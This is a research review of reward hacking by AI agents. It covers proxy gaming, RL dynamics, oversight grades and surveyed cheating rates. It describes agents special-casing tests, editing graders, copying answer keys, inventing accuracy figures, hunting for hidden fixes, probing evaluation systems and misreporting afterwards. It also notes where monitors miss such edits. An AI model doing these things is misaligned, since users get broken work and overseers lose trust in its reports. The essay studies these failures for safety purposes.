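# Reward hacking as a barrier to deploying more autonomous AI agents

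## What reward hacking is and why it matters more when agents work alone

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a check without doing the task its designer intended. A check is any test, grader or review used to judge success. The problem first drew attention in programs that learned to play games, and it now turns up in AI agents, which are language models that take many steps with tools to finish a task, such as repairing software. *Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by the AI researcher Lilian Weng (November 2024), describes some models that learn to modify unit tests (small automatic tests of a piece of code) so that their code passes, and others that give answers mimicking the user's own preferences. Weng called such cases "likely one of the major blockers" to deploying AI in more autonomous uses.

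Only evidence from real work, not counts of hacks in a laboratory, can settle whether reward hacking holds back deployment. For it to be a barrier, agents must game checks in the kind of work people want to hand over, ordinary safeguards must miss a good part of the gaming, and this must be a real reason for keeping agents under close supervision. It would not be a barrier if the gaming were rare or easy to catch, or if honest mistakes, security holes and legal liability would stop deployment at the same point anyway. Cheating rates, meaning the share of runs in which an agent games a check, vary widely. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reported 0.8% for one current model and 62.8% for another on the same tests.

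### How training on a proxy teaches gaming

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the classic example of reward hacking, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people would take the goal to be finishing the race quickly. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress round the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored on average 20% more than human players.

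The score in that game was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers wanted. Crossing the finish line did not affect it. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning (RL), which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a high score. DeepMind (2020) traced the failure to reward shaping, which means giving an agent small rewards along the way so that it learns faster. Shaping can change which behaviour earns the most reward, as it did in this game.

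With coding agents, the proxy is usually a set of tests. Suppose a hotel's booking program charges for one night when a guest stays from 28 February to 1 March 2024. The stay was two nights because 2024 was a leap year, so a test for it fails. An agent told to fix the bug can correct the calendar arithmetic, or it can add a line that returns "2" for exactly those dates, which programmers call special-casing the test. The test passes either way, but with the special case, the program will still undercharge guests for the same stay in 2028.

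Developers train agents on thousands of tasks much like this one. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), they usually build a task by taking an old bug and its fix from a public code repository and winding the code back to a date before the fix. They then give the agent the bug report and run tests that failed before the real fix and passed after it. These tests are normally hidden from the agent, which makes special-casing harder, but an agent may still delete or edit tests it can reach, or make the program exit early with a signal that means success. Since the builders usually copy the whole repository before winding it back, an agent can also look for the original fix in what they left behind. According to *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper by the Qwen team, who train coding models, rewards of this type typically depend only on the final state of the code, not on how the agent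 got there.

These tricks need different fixes. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) separates flawed rewards, where the behaviour is valid under the scoring rules but misses their purpose, from flawed environments, where the agent avoids the task by exploiting a bug or an omission. The boat is a case of flawed rewards, and so is the special-cased hotel test, because the code returns the output the test checks for. A designer would fix the hotel case by adding more tests. More tests would do little to stop an agent that edits the test file, so the designer would lock the file instead. The paper acknowledges that the boundary between the two categories is fuzzy.

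In one common form of RL, the algorithm collects a batch of attempts at the same task, compares each score with the batch average, and makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely. This reinforces gaming whenever a gamed check produces an above-average score. Suppose eight attempts at the hotel bug produce one honest fix, one special case and six failures, with a score of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. The average is 0.25, so the honest fix and the special case both score 0.75 above it and get the same reinforcement. This kind of training teaches gaming most strongly on hard tasks. If no attempt fixes a harder bug honestly and the special case is the only pass, the average falls to 0.125, and the special case scores 0.875 above it, with no honest fix to reinforce.

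In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) calls it "almost tautologically true" that successful cheating gets reinforced, and cites some direct evidence from the Qwen team's training runs. When the team blocked certain actions on GitHub, where much public code is kept, agents tried to get round the block with other commands. Weng warns that a weak agent may never find the loophole in a reward, so a clean record with last year's model is little evidence that the check is sound.

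Reward hacking learned in training can persist in the model a developer releases. The system card (the safety document that accompanies a new model) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, describes a case. The model sometimes returned the values a test expected instead of writing a general solution, and sometimes changed the tests to match its code. It often left a comment in the code disclosing the special case. Anthropic attributed this to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. User testing missed the behaviour, which was rare in normal use and appeared mostly in agentic coding, typically after several legitimate attempts had failed. Automated classifiers caught it in the training transcripts, and Anthropic released the model with partial fixes. Ordinary trials were therefore worst at finding the behaviour in long stretches of independent work, which make up most of what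 an autonomous agent does.

The problem continued with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Anthropic's Transparency Hub reports in its 2026 entry on the model that Claude hid code changes from the automated grader to pass some training exercises.

Reward hacking can appear and spread among agents without further training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. The instruction matters for interpreting the 33%, because it comes close to telling agents that passing the tests is the goal, though many real instructions do the same ("get the tests passing"). It explains the copying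 less well, because most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected".

### A definition in symbols

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A policy, written π, is the agent's whole way of behaving: for each situation, the probability of each action open to it. Let J₁(π) be the proxy's expected return, which is the total score the policy earns on average, and let J₂(π) be the expected return counted in what people really want. The proxy is hackable, for a given environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

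J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In words, some change of policy raises the average score and makes the real result worse.

Suppose two agents each receive 100 bugs like the hotel's, and each can fix 60 of them. The candid agent reports the other 40 as unfixed, while the gaming agent special-cases them so their tests pass. The proxy gives 1 point for each bug whose tests pass. The true return is 1 for a real fix, 0 for a failure the agent admits, and −1 for a failure it disguises, because someone will build on that code.

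| Policy | Fixed | Admitted failures | Disguised failures | Proxy return per bug | True return per bug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid (π) | 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gaming (π′) | 60 | 0 | 40 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Switching from the candid policy to the gaming one raises the proxy from 0.60 to 1.00 but lowers the true return from 0.60 to 0.20, so the proxy is hackable. The two agents repair software equally well, and the entire difference comes from disguising failures. If a disguised failure did no more harm than an admitted one, both true returns would be 0.60 and this pair would not meet the definition.

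Whether a simpler proxy is safe depends on which rewards it leaves out. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards the attic and bedroom but ignores the kitchen is safe. A proxy that rewards only the attic is unsafe, because cleaning just the attic scores 1 and leaves one clean room, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 and leaves two.

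Their general result is that if an agent can choose among its actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or one of the two rewards is constant. In the constant case, either the proxy gives the agent no guidance or every outcome is equally good. The result holds because expected return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each situation, weighted by how often the policy takes that action there. If the two rewards rank policies differently and neither is constant, some change in the probabilities raises the expected return on one and lowers it on the other.

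This standard is strict, as the paper acknowledges. It establishes only that a harmful change of policy exists, not whether training will find it or how much harm it would do. With a finite set of policies, some non-trivial safe proxies always exist. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines hacking relative to a reference policy, such as the way people already do the job. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than the reference policy achieves. For instance, average driving speed correlates with shorter commutes when people drive normally, but an agent trained on speed alone can get worse results than typical human drivers.

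The rival definition is probably more useful to someone deciding what to delegate. If the hotel's own programmers would score 0.50 on the same bugs, the gaming agent, which scores 0.20, is worse than having no agent.

### Training, evaluation and work

The harm from reward hacking depends on whether it happens during training, evaluation or real work. If the agent special-cases the hotel test during training, nobody is billed wrongly, but the training changes the model, which carries the habit into later tasks. During an evaluation, a developer or customer tests a finished model to decide what to trust it with. Gaming the test doesn't change the model, but it leads to a worse decision because they see a score of 100 instead of the 60 it would have earned without gaming the test. When the agent is doing real work, the wrong code goes into the booking system.

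Reward hacking during evaluations can be elaborate. Rogero recounts that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a web-research test, and looked for the answer key online. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones.

Work often has no formal grader. The check may be the tests a team already runs, or a busy person reading the agent's closing summary. An agent can game the reader's check by overselling, which means reporting more success, or more certainty of it, than the work supports. An agent that special-cases the hotel test and then writes "leap-year bug fixed" has got past both the tests and the reader.

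A model that shows no reward hacking in one of these settings may still do it in another. Anthropic found none when it scanned Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning on 9,833 varied prompts, even though similar monitoring had first revealed some of the behavior. The prompts in the scan were not the kind that provoked it.

### Honest errors, misreadings and outside manipulation

Agents fail in many ways that aren't reward hacking. An agent might rewrite the hotel's calendar so that every fourth year is a leap year, forgetting that 2100 won't be one. The program would pass the tests and still be wrong, but the agent would have made an honest mistake. It might also misread "fix the number of nights" as meaning the number printed on the invoice, and leave the charge alone. Or a stranger might manipulate the agent by planting text in the bug report that tells it to copy guests' card numbers to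 an outside address, which security researchers call prompt injection.

One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the agent's action would have had any point without the check. The botched leap-year rule would still have been an attempt to count nights, but the line that returns "2" for one pair of dates only serves to pass the test.

*SpecBench* (2026) compares agents' scores on visible tests with their scores on held-out tests, which cover the same requirements but which the agents never see. Asked to write a compiler (a program that translates source code into something a computer can run), one agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line lookup table. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. On a database task, agents often wrote separate code for each kind of query, and the parts failed when a held-out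 test combined them. *SpecBench* counts the gap in scores in both cases but treats only the lookup table as deliberate gaming. Reward hacking does not strictly require intent, since the boat in 2016 had no real intent. Still, a gap between visible and held-out scores is evidence of a weak check, and someone has to read the code before treating it as evidence of gaming.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a safety feature in the company's coding agent, lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: overeagerness, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues a goal of its own. The list does not include reward hacking by name, but reward hacking can overlap with overeagerness. In one incident in the article that comes very close to reward hacking, a command to deploy software failed a preliminary check, and the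 agent retried with a flag that skips verification.

Although the hotel loses money either way, it matters whether the agent made an honest mistake or gamed the test. Honest mistakes can occur more or less anywhere, so a decent test catches some of them, whereas gaming is concentrated in whatever the test doesn't check. Adding another leap-year test would expose most bad calendar code, but an agent that can read the new test can special-case it too.

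### Four grades of autonomy

Autonomy is how much an agent does before a person approves or inspects it. It depends on the deployment as much as on the model. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build such systems, describes autonomy as a setting in the software around the model that an operator can adjust for each task and tool. Four levels of autonomy cover most of the range.

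| Grade | When a person looks | What happens to the special-cased fix |
|---|---|---|
| A person approves each action | Before every command or edit | The person can refuse it while it is one line on a screen |
| A person reviews work before it takes effect | Once, when the work is finished | The person has to notice it among all the other changes |
| A person reviews work afterwards | When the change is already live | Guests may already have paid the wrong bill |
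| A person inspects a sample | For some pieces of work only | It probably stays, because the tests alone approved it |

In the earlier example, suppose a special case that a reviewer catches counts as an admitted failure, worth 0. If reviewers catch nine in ten, the gaming agent's true return is 0.56, only slightly below the candid agent's 0.60. If they catch half, it drops to 0.40, and with no review it is 0.20. The agent behaves the same way in all three cases. As people review less, they have to rely on the automated tests instead, and the agent has learned to satisfy those same tests.

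Reviewing a random sample of an agent's work can easily miss reward hacking. If an agent delivers 200 fixes a week, four of them special-cased, and an engineer reads ten at random, the engineer has about a 19% chance of seeing at least one of the four.

The strictest grade also has problems. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent accept 93% of the approval prompts they see, and many stop paying close attention. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes similar problems with human oversight in general. A human "in the loop", who approves each decision, starts rubber-stamping under a heavy load. One "on the loop", who watches for exceptions, loses vigilance, and one "over the loop", who reviews overall performance, learns of individual harm late. A deployment that is nominally at the strictest grade can therefore end up relying on automated checks.

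Anthropic responded by handing the approvals to a monitor, which is a model or person that reads an agent's actions or written reasoning to flag misconduct. This monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and let through 17% of 52 actions that had overstepped what the user wanted. But it is built to stop dangerous acts, such as deleting shared data. Edits to files inside the project, such as a special-cased hotel test, skip the monitor on the reasoning that people can review them later.

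Oversight has a similar gap when it relies on the agent to call for help. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents by the user's role, from operator to observer. At its "approver" level, the agent involves the user only when it fails, reaches a risky state or needs a permission the user has reserved. If the agent games its test, the test no longer shows the failure that would have led it to involve the user.

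Some deployments divide human review into stages. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports on a Nolla Health system that writes initial prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review. The company's twelve-month agreement with the state, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), states that it is not an endorsement of the technology.

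*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that agents gain autonomy gradually. Because people cannot approve every action in long tasks, it says developers should use data on demonstrated performance to decide when to relax approval, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". This is sensible, provided the agent could not game the source of the data. In the hotel example, the gaming agent passes 100 out of 100 tests and the candid one passes 60, so a manager who relied on test results would give the gaming agent more freedom.

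## How often current agents game their checks

Published cheating rates for AI agents range from under 1% to about 80%. Models differ a great deal, but much of the range comes from tests that define cheating differently and give agents different opportunities to do it.

Most of the evidence comes from four comparisons. The AI safety firm Gray Swan launched the newest, *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied cybersecurity tasks in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested models from 2024 and 2025 on data work. *Coding or Cheating?* gave hard software bugs to Claude Opus 4.8 and eight Chinese models.

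| Study | Tasks | Runs per model | What counted as cheating, and how testers found it | Rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | 25 scenarios of ordinary agent work | 125 or more | Tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal by means that defeat its purpose, or overstepping set limits | 0.8% to 62.8% (20 models) |
| AISI | Breaking into a simulated system to find a hidden string | 475 | Acting outside the task's scope or against its rules; a language model read every run | 7.8% to 14.1% (5 models) |
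| Thaman | Data processing, log analysis and similar work | 40 single tasks and 35 chains of tasks | Six kinds of exploit; fixed rules applied to the logs | 0% to 13.9% (13 models) |
| *Coding or Cheating?* | 20 tasks from Linux, FFmpeg and LLVM | 60 | Hunting for the finished fix; a classification of the commands in each run | No overall rate; nearly every model tried (9 models) |

### What the tests found

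On Gray Swan's tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Faisal reports 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, and four open-weight models, which anyone can download, in 16.6% to 44.1%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

The gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be chance, but the order near the top is uncertain. Each score is an average over 25 scenarios, so an agent that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. A score of 4.1% could mean that an agent cheats often in one kind of task or occasionally in all of them. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan funds these tests itself under written rules on conflicts of interest, but it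 also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The AISI figures cover a much narrower range. The agents' task was to hack, but only within a set scope, and no prompt encouraged them to go beyond it. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Each model had 475 runs. If the runs are treated as independent, each rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, which is too wide to rank the three OpenAI models.

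These rates include failed attempts. Agents searched the internet for published solutions, attacked machines that were not the target, and probed the evaluation software for the answer. In one task that a setup error had made impossible to solve, the agent wrote code, ran it on an outside internet service, and tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

AISI then asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models did not consistently acknowledge the attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but called it allowed, which AISI thinks may have been a genuine misunderstanding. Their written reasoning was not much more informative. It often contained nothing about the cheating, though in some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. Asking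 an agent whether it cheated is easy, but it does not work well as a safeguard.

Thaman's tasks could all be solved honestly, so they test whether agents take shortcuts they do not need. In one, the agent had to pick out certain records from a large service log, which took about eight steps to do honestly. OpenAI's o3 listed the contents of the task folder, found the grader's file of precomputed answers, and copied it in two steps. In another, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small prediction model. It read the program that checked submissions and worked out that the program never opened the trained model. It then invented plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty file. In its reasoning, the model described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". Thaman found an explicit rationale of this kind in 72% of the hacking episodes.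 AISI's later results with newer models were much less encouraging for anyone hoping to catch cheating by reading an agent's reasoning.

*Coding or Cheating?* ensured that no shortcut could succeed by cutting off the network, making the files read-only and removing every later version of the code from the repository. Most of the agents looked for the answer anyway, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. They first looked for newer versions of the code on other branches, then searched the raw storage of git (the version-control system) and finally the whole disk for a stray copy of the fix. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did nearly all of this while working on a timing bug in Linux, and gave up only when every search had failed. Its reasoning shows that it recognised the setup as a benchmark and guessed that whoever built it might have left the fix behind.

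The models differed sharply in how often they searched for the answer. One of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks was a build problem for which searching the installed packages was arguably part of the job. Of the other nine, two MiniMax models searched for the answer on eight, and Kimi K2.7 Code on none. Across all 20 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 searched only on the build problem. The searches found nothing because the environment was sealed. On a developer's own computer, the same commands would have reached the home directory, other projects and stored passwords.

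The highest figure comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to Rogero, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (May 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks in an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. It used elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. The figure covers one model on an unfinished benchmark, so it shows how high the rate can go under bad conditions rather than how Opus 4.6 usually behaves.

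### Why the figures differ so widely

Some of the disagreement is about what to count, and Gray Swan uses a broad definition. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a build cache (a store of reusable files) shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Deleting the file did free up space, so the action served a purpose beyond passing a check, and it looks more like overeagerness than reward hacking in the narrow sense. A model with a high score may be prone to fooling the scorer, careless with other people's files, or both. Better tests would help with the first problem, and tighter file permissions would help with the second.

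Researchers also disagree about whether a model cheats when it recalls a bug fix from training, as it may for many bugs in public code. *Coding or Cheating?* treats this as honest work, since the knowledge was in the model before the run began. *Shortcutting the Fix* (2026), a study of three open-weight models, counts it as an exploit. In one case, GLM 5.3 Flash remembered that a fix for a video decoder existed and then tried to download it. The attempted download is where cheating began under the first definition, but under the second the model could have cheated earlier by recalling the fix itself, without running any commands.

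Studies also report cheating as a share of different totals. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found that 37.1% of passes involved cheating. AISI's lower figures, 7.8% to 14.1%, are shares of all runs. In Kouremetis's data, 41.5% of runs passed and only 26.1% passed honestly, so cheated passes made up about 15% of all runs. This is still not equivalent to AISI's measure, which also counts failed attempts to cheat.

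Rates also depend heavily on whether a shortcut is available. Claude Opus 4.8 showed almost no gaming in the sealed environment but did badly in an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Rogero reports that Cursor had another model review 731 of Claude's runs on public software tasks, and the reviewer judged that 63% of the successful fixes came from retrieving a known solution. Opportunity doesn't fully explain the rates, since other models searched for answers in the sealed environment and Claude did not. Definitions probably contribute too, since *Coding or Cheating?* counts a routine look through a repository's full history as ordinary engineering, even if it happens to turn up the fix.

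Other agents can also affect how often an agent cheats. Vaid placed agents in networks of 256, where 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated and only 2% of the rest did. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat 70% of the time on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% for agents that had seen nothing. A rate measured on agents working alone may therefore be a poor guide to how the same model behaves in a team.

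Finally, every rate depends on who or what judges the runs. Kouremetis cites earlier audits of cybersecurity runs that found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from one benchmark and in 3.4% of successful runs in another study. Newer models may explain part of the jump to 37.1%, but closer inspection probably does too. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. In *Shortcutting the Fix*, panels of language models judged the runs and agreed with people 87.8% of the time. An error rate of that size is tolerable when half of all runs involve cheating, but if the true rate were 1%, errors could outnumber the real cases.

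Thaman checked the automatic rules by reading 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones. Three of the flagged runs were false alarms, and none of the unflagged runs contained cheating. This is reassuring, but with a sample of 50, up to about 6% of all unflagged runs could still contain cheating. If the rules flagged 5% of a model's runs and missed cheating in 6% of the rest, the model's true cheating rate would be more than double the published one.

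### What predicts a high rate

Task difficulty is the most consistent predictor of gaming. In *Coding or Cheating?*, the only two tasks on which no model hunted for the answer were correcting a malformed email address in a copyright notice and adding a label to an image format. Thaman found that models with almost no exploits on standard tasks used them more often on harder variants, and Rogero reports that METR found much the same. In chains of five tasks, Thaman's agents cheated 8.1% of the time on the main tasks and 2.3% on much simpler ones. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) reports that models took more shortcuts as logic puzzles grew more complex.

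This complicates plans to give agents more autonomy, because the work people most want to delegate for hours at a time is often hard. The easy tasks, on which agents rarely cheat, are also the ones a person can check quickly.

Training by reinforcement learning (RL) also predicts cheating. Thaman compared two models that DeepSeek built on the same base. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on worked examples, cheated 0.6% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by RL directly from the base model, cheated 13.9% of the time, and the gap appeared in all four families of tasks. As Thaman acknowledges, the two models differ in all of their later training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of RL.

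*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after RL training for reasoning, using eight settings, most of them outside coding. In one, a customer-service agent could withhold a rating link from angry customers. In another, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. Gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170% of its earlier rate. On average it rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others, as one would expect if the models had learned to game mainly from coding exercises. But part of the increase may reflect greater competence, since the models without RL sometimes couldn't get far enough into a complicated task to cheat on it.

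The clearest causal evidence comes from a controlled experiment in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, which trained the same small model with two different checks. One accepted any answer that gave the right results on the examples provided, while the other also required the answer to hold up on logically equivalent versions of the puzzle. With the weaker check, the gap between the reward the model earned and the reward it deserved grew steadily over 500 training steps. With the stronger check, no gap opened. In this experiment, RL caused hacking only when the check was weak, which would also explain how GPT-6.2 Astra can have the lowest rate on Gray Swan's list despite extensive RL training.

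More reasoning seems to increase gaming slightly. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested at both low and high reasoning effort gamed their tasks more often at high effort, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. Every model also had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced gaming, and the two Claude models gamed at least as often with no reasoning as at any other level. A buyer therefore can't assume that a rate measured at one effort level holds at another, or rely on lowering the effort level to reduce gaming.

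Rates also differ between developers. Claude models had the lowest rates in AISI's study and in that of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, where Grok 4 had the highest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the only 0% that Thaman singles out, while Grok 4's successor, Grok 4.7, came second from bottom on Gray Swan's list. But rates also vary widely among models from the same developer. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the 80% that METR reported, and Claude Opus 5 scored 14.1% on Gray Swan's tasks, worse than one of the Gemini 4 models. Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8% on the same tasks.

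Findings still conflict on whether more capable models cheat more, as Rogero describes. Cursor found that they generally do, except among GPT models. ImpossibleBench, which uses coding tasks whose tests contradict their instructions, found the same pattern, except among Claude models. *SpecBench* found less hacking by more capable models. AISI saw no clear relationship and concluded that cheating depends a good deal on how developers train a model, including its alignment training, and not only on its capability.

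These results are easier to reconcile if capability has two opposite effects. A stronger agent can solve more tasks honestly, so it has less reason to cheat, but it is also better at finding shortcuts when it gets stuck. Suppose an agent cheats whenever it can't solve a task honestly and can find a shortcut. A weak agent that gets stuck on 60% of tasks and finds a shortcut in 20% of those will cheat on 12% of all tasks. A stronger agent that gets stuck on 20% and finds a shortcut in half of those will cheat on 10%. If its owner then gives it harder tasks and it gets stuck on 60% of them, it will cheat on 30%. Real agents don't follow such a simple rule, but the example shows how studies can reach opposite conclusions about whether capability reduces cheating.

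### What a buyer can infer from a low rate

A low cheating rate on a broad set of private tasks is useful evidence that a model has no strong habit of cheating on ordinary work. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter, whom Faisal quotes, describes the aim as checking for "reasonable alignment in there by default". On the same test, a score of 1% is a good reason to prefer a model over one that scores 50%, but a poor reason to prefer it over one that scores 4%, given the confidence intervals. Scores of 1% on one test and 10% on another give no reason to prefer either model.

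Even a low rate adds up when an agent does a lot of work. If the hotel's agent delivers 200 fixes a week, a rate of 0.8% would mean one or two gamed fixes every week, and 4.1% would mean about eight. A rate of zero in a short test rules out only the models that cheat most often, because an agent that cheats in 7% of runs would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of completing 40 runs without cheating.

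The buyer also has to consider how closely the test resembles the job. A published rate is least informative about long, difficult tasks in a company's own systems, where the shortcuts are different and nobody has blocked them. The rate also applies only to the version tested. On Gray Swan's tasks, Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Claude Opus 5.5.

### Whether the newest models are improving

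The drop from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is one sign of progress, and Google's Gemini 4 models all scored far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI also reports that, in a simulation using more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, those flags cover more than reward hacking, and OpenAI was assessing its own product.

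Some of this improvement may come from greater capability. On a fixed set of tasks, stronger models get stuck less often, so their cheating rates can fall even if they are just as willing to cheat when stuck. To measure whether models have become less willing to cheat, testers would have to make the tasks harder as the models improve and compare cheating rates at the same level of honest success.

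The evidence from harder tasks is less encouraging. The cheating rates AISI measured did not fall steadily from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had run on the same software tasks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took unsanctioned actions at a higher rate than either GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software the target depends on. The prompts only asked the models to complete a cybersecurity test, and to see what the model would attempt, AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks.

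GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on everyday coding but worse on simulated hacking. OpenAI may have fixed the problem before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, the model with the 0.8% rate. But a low rate on ordinary tasks would not show this, because GPT-6 Astra also looked like an improvement on ordinary tasks.

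## Why a high test score can overstate what an agent can do alone

Benchmark scores are the usual evidence that an agent can handle a long job alone. OpenAI reports that the best models' pass rate on the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a popular software benchmark, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An agent can inflate a score like this by obtaining the answer instead of working it out, or by building something that satisfies only the tests it can see. *The Verification Horizon* lists both among the shortcuts that agents take in coding runs.

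An agent that scores well by looking up answers will do worse on a job nobody has done before, because there is nothing to look up. An agent that works only to pass the visible tests will deliver work that looks finished but may not be, and on a larger job those tests usually miss more of what matters.

### Looking up the answer

Like most coding tasks of this kind, those in SWE-bench Pro come from past changes to real software, so the correct code for a public project is usually on the internet. Cursor audited Claude Opus 4.8 on this benchmark at its highest effort level and found that it had retrieved 63% of its successful fixes. Jain explains in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the auditing model did not see which runs had passed. In 57% of all runs, Claude found the accepted fix or the corrected file on the public web and reproduced it almost word for word. In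 9%, it found the fix in the copy of the project's history that came with the task.

Agents sometimes worked out that an answer must already exist. One task involved a 2019 bug in jq, a small data-processing program. The agent tried to reproduce the bug, but the installed copy of jq was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent inferred that someone had solved the problem and searched for the solution. Another agent found a web page that showed the benchmark's hidden tests and the correct code.

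Cursor then deleted the project histories, blocked the internet except for sites that supply standard software packages, and ran the benchmark again. Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Cursor sells coding tools and promotes its own private benchmark, so it has a commercial reason to cast doubt on public ones. But its own model had the largest drop, which makes the result easier to believe.

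Lookups can distort comparisons between models more than they distort any one score. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, Opus 4.8 appeared to beat Opus 4.6 by about 15 points at the highest effort setting, but it led by 6 points in the sealed environment. Of the 18 model configurations in Jain's table, Composer 2.5 ranked ninth under ordinary conditions and last under sealed conditions.

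Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI, the company that publishes SWE-bench Pro, found a similar pattern under a stricter definition. For *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, they audited 3,810 passing runs on five benchmarks. They counted a violation only if the agent had knowingly used a specific exploit and had affected or meant to affect its grade. On SWE-bench Pro tasks that all the compared models passed, the violation rate rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, and from 2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to 68% for its GPT-5.6 Sol.

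The newest models in the audit had far lower cheating rates, at 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. This may not reflect better behaviour, because the researchers used existing runs, some of which gave models easier access to the internet and project histories. The comparison also leaves out failed tasks, and a model that stops cheating on a task often fails it. This explains only a little of the fall from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, since Fable 5 had cheated on 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed.

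In the same comparison, Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, but Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13. A buyer who went by the number of passes would have chosen the model that cheated more.

Developers can fool themselves this way too. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a training run at the AI company Poolside whose score on SWE-bench Pro jumped 20% over a weekend, to about 64%. That would have put a fairly small model at the top of the leaderboard. The team became suspicious because no other benchmark showed the jump, and they found that the task files still contained the projects' later history.

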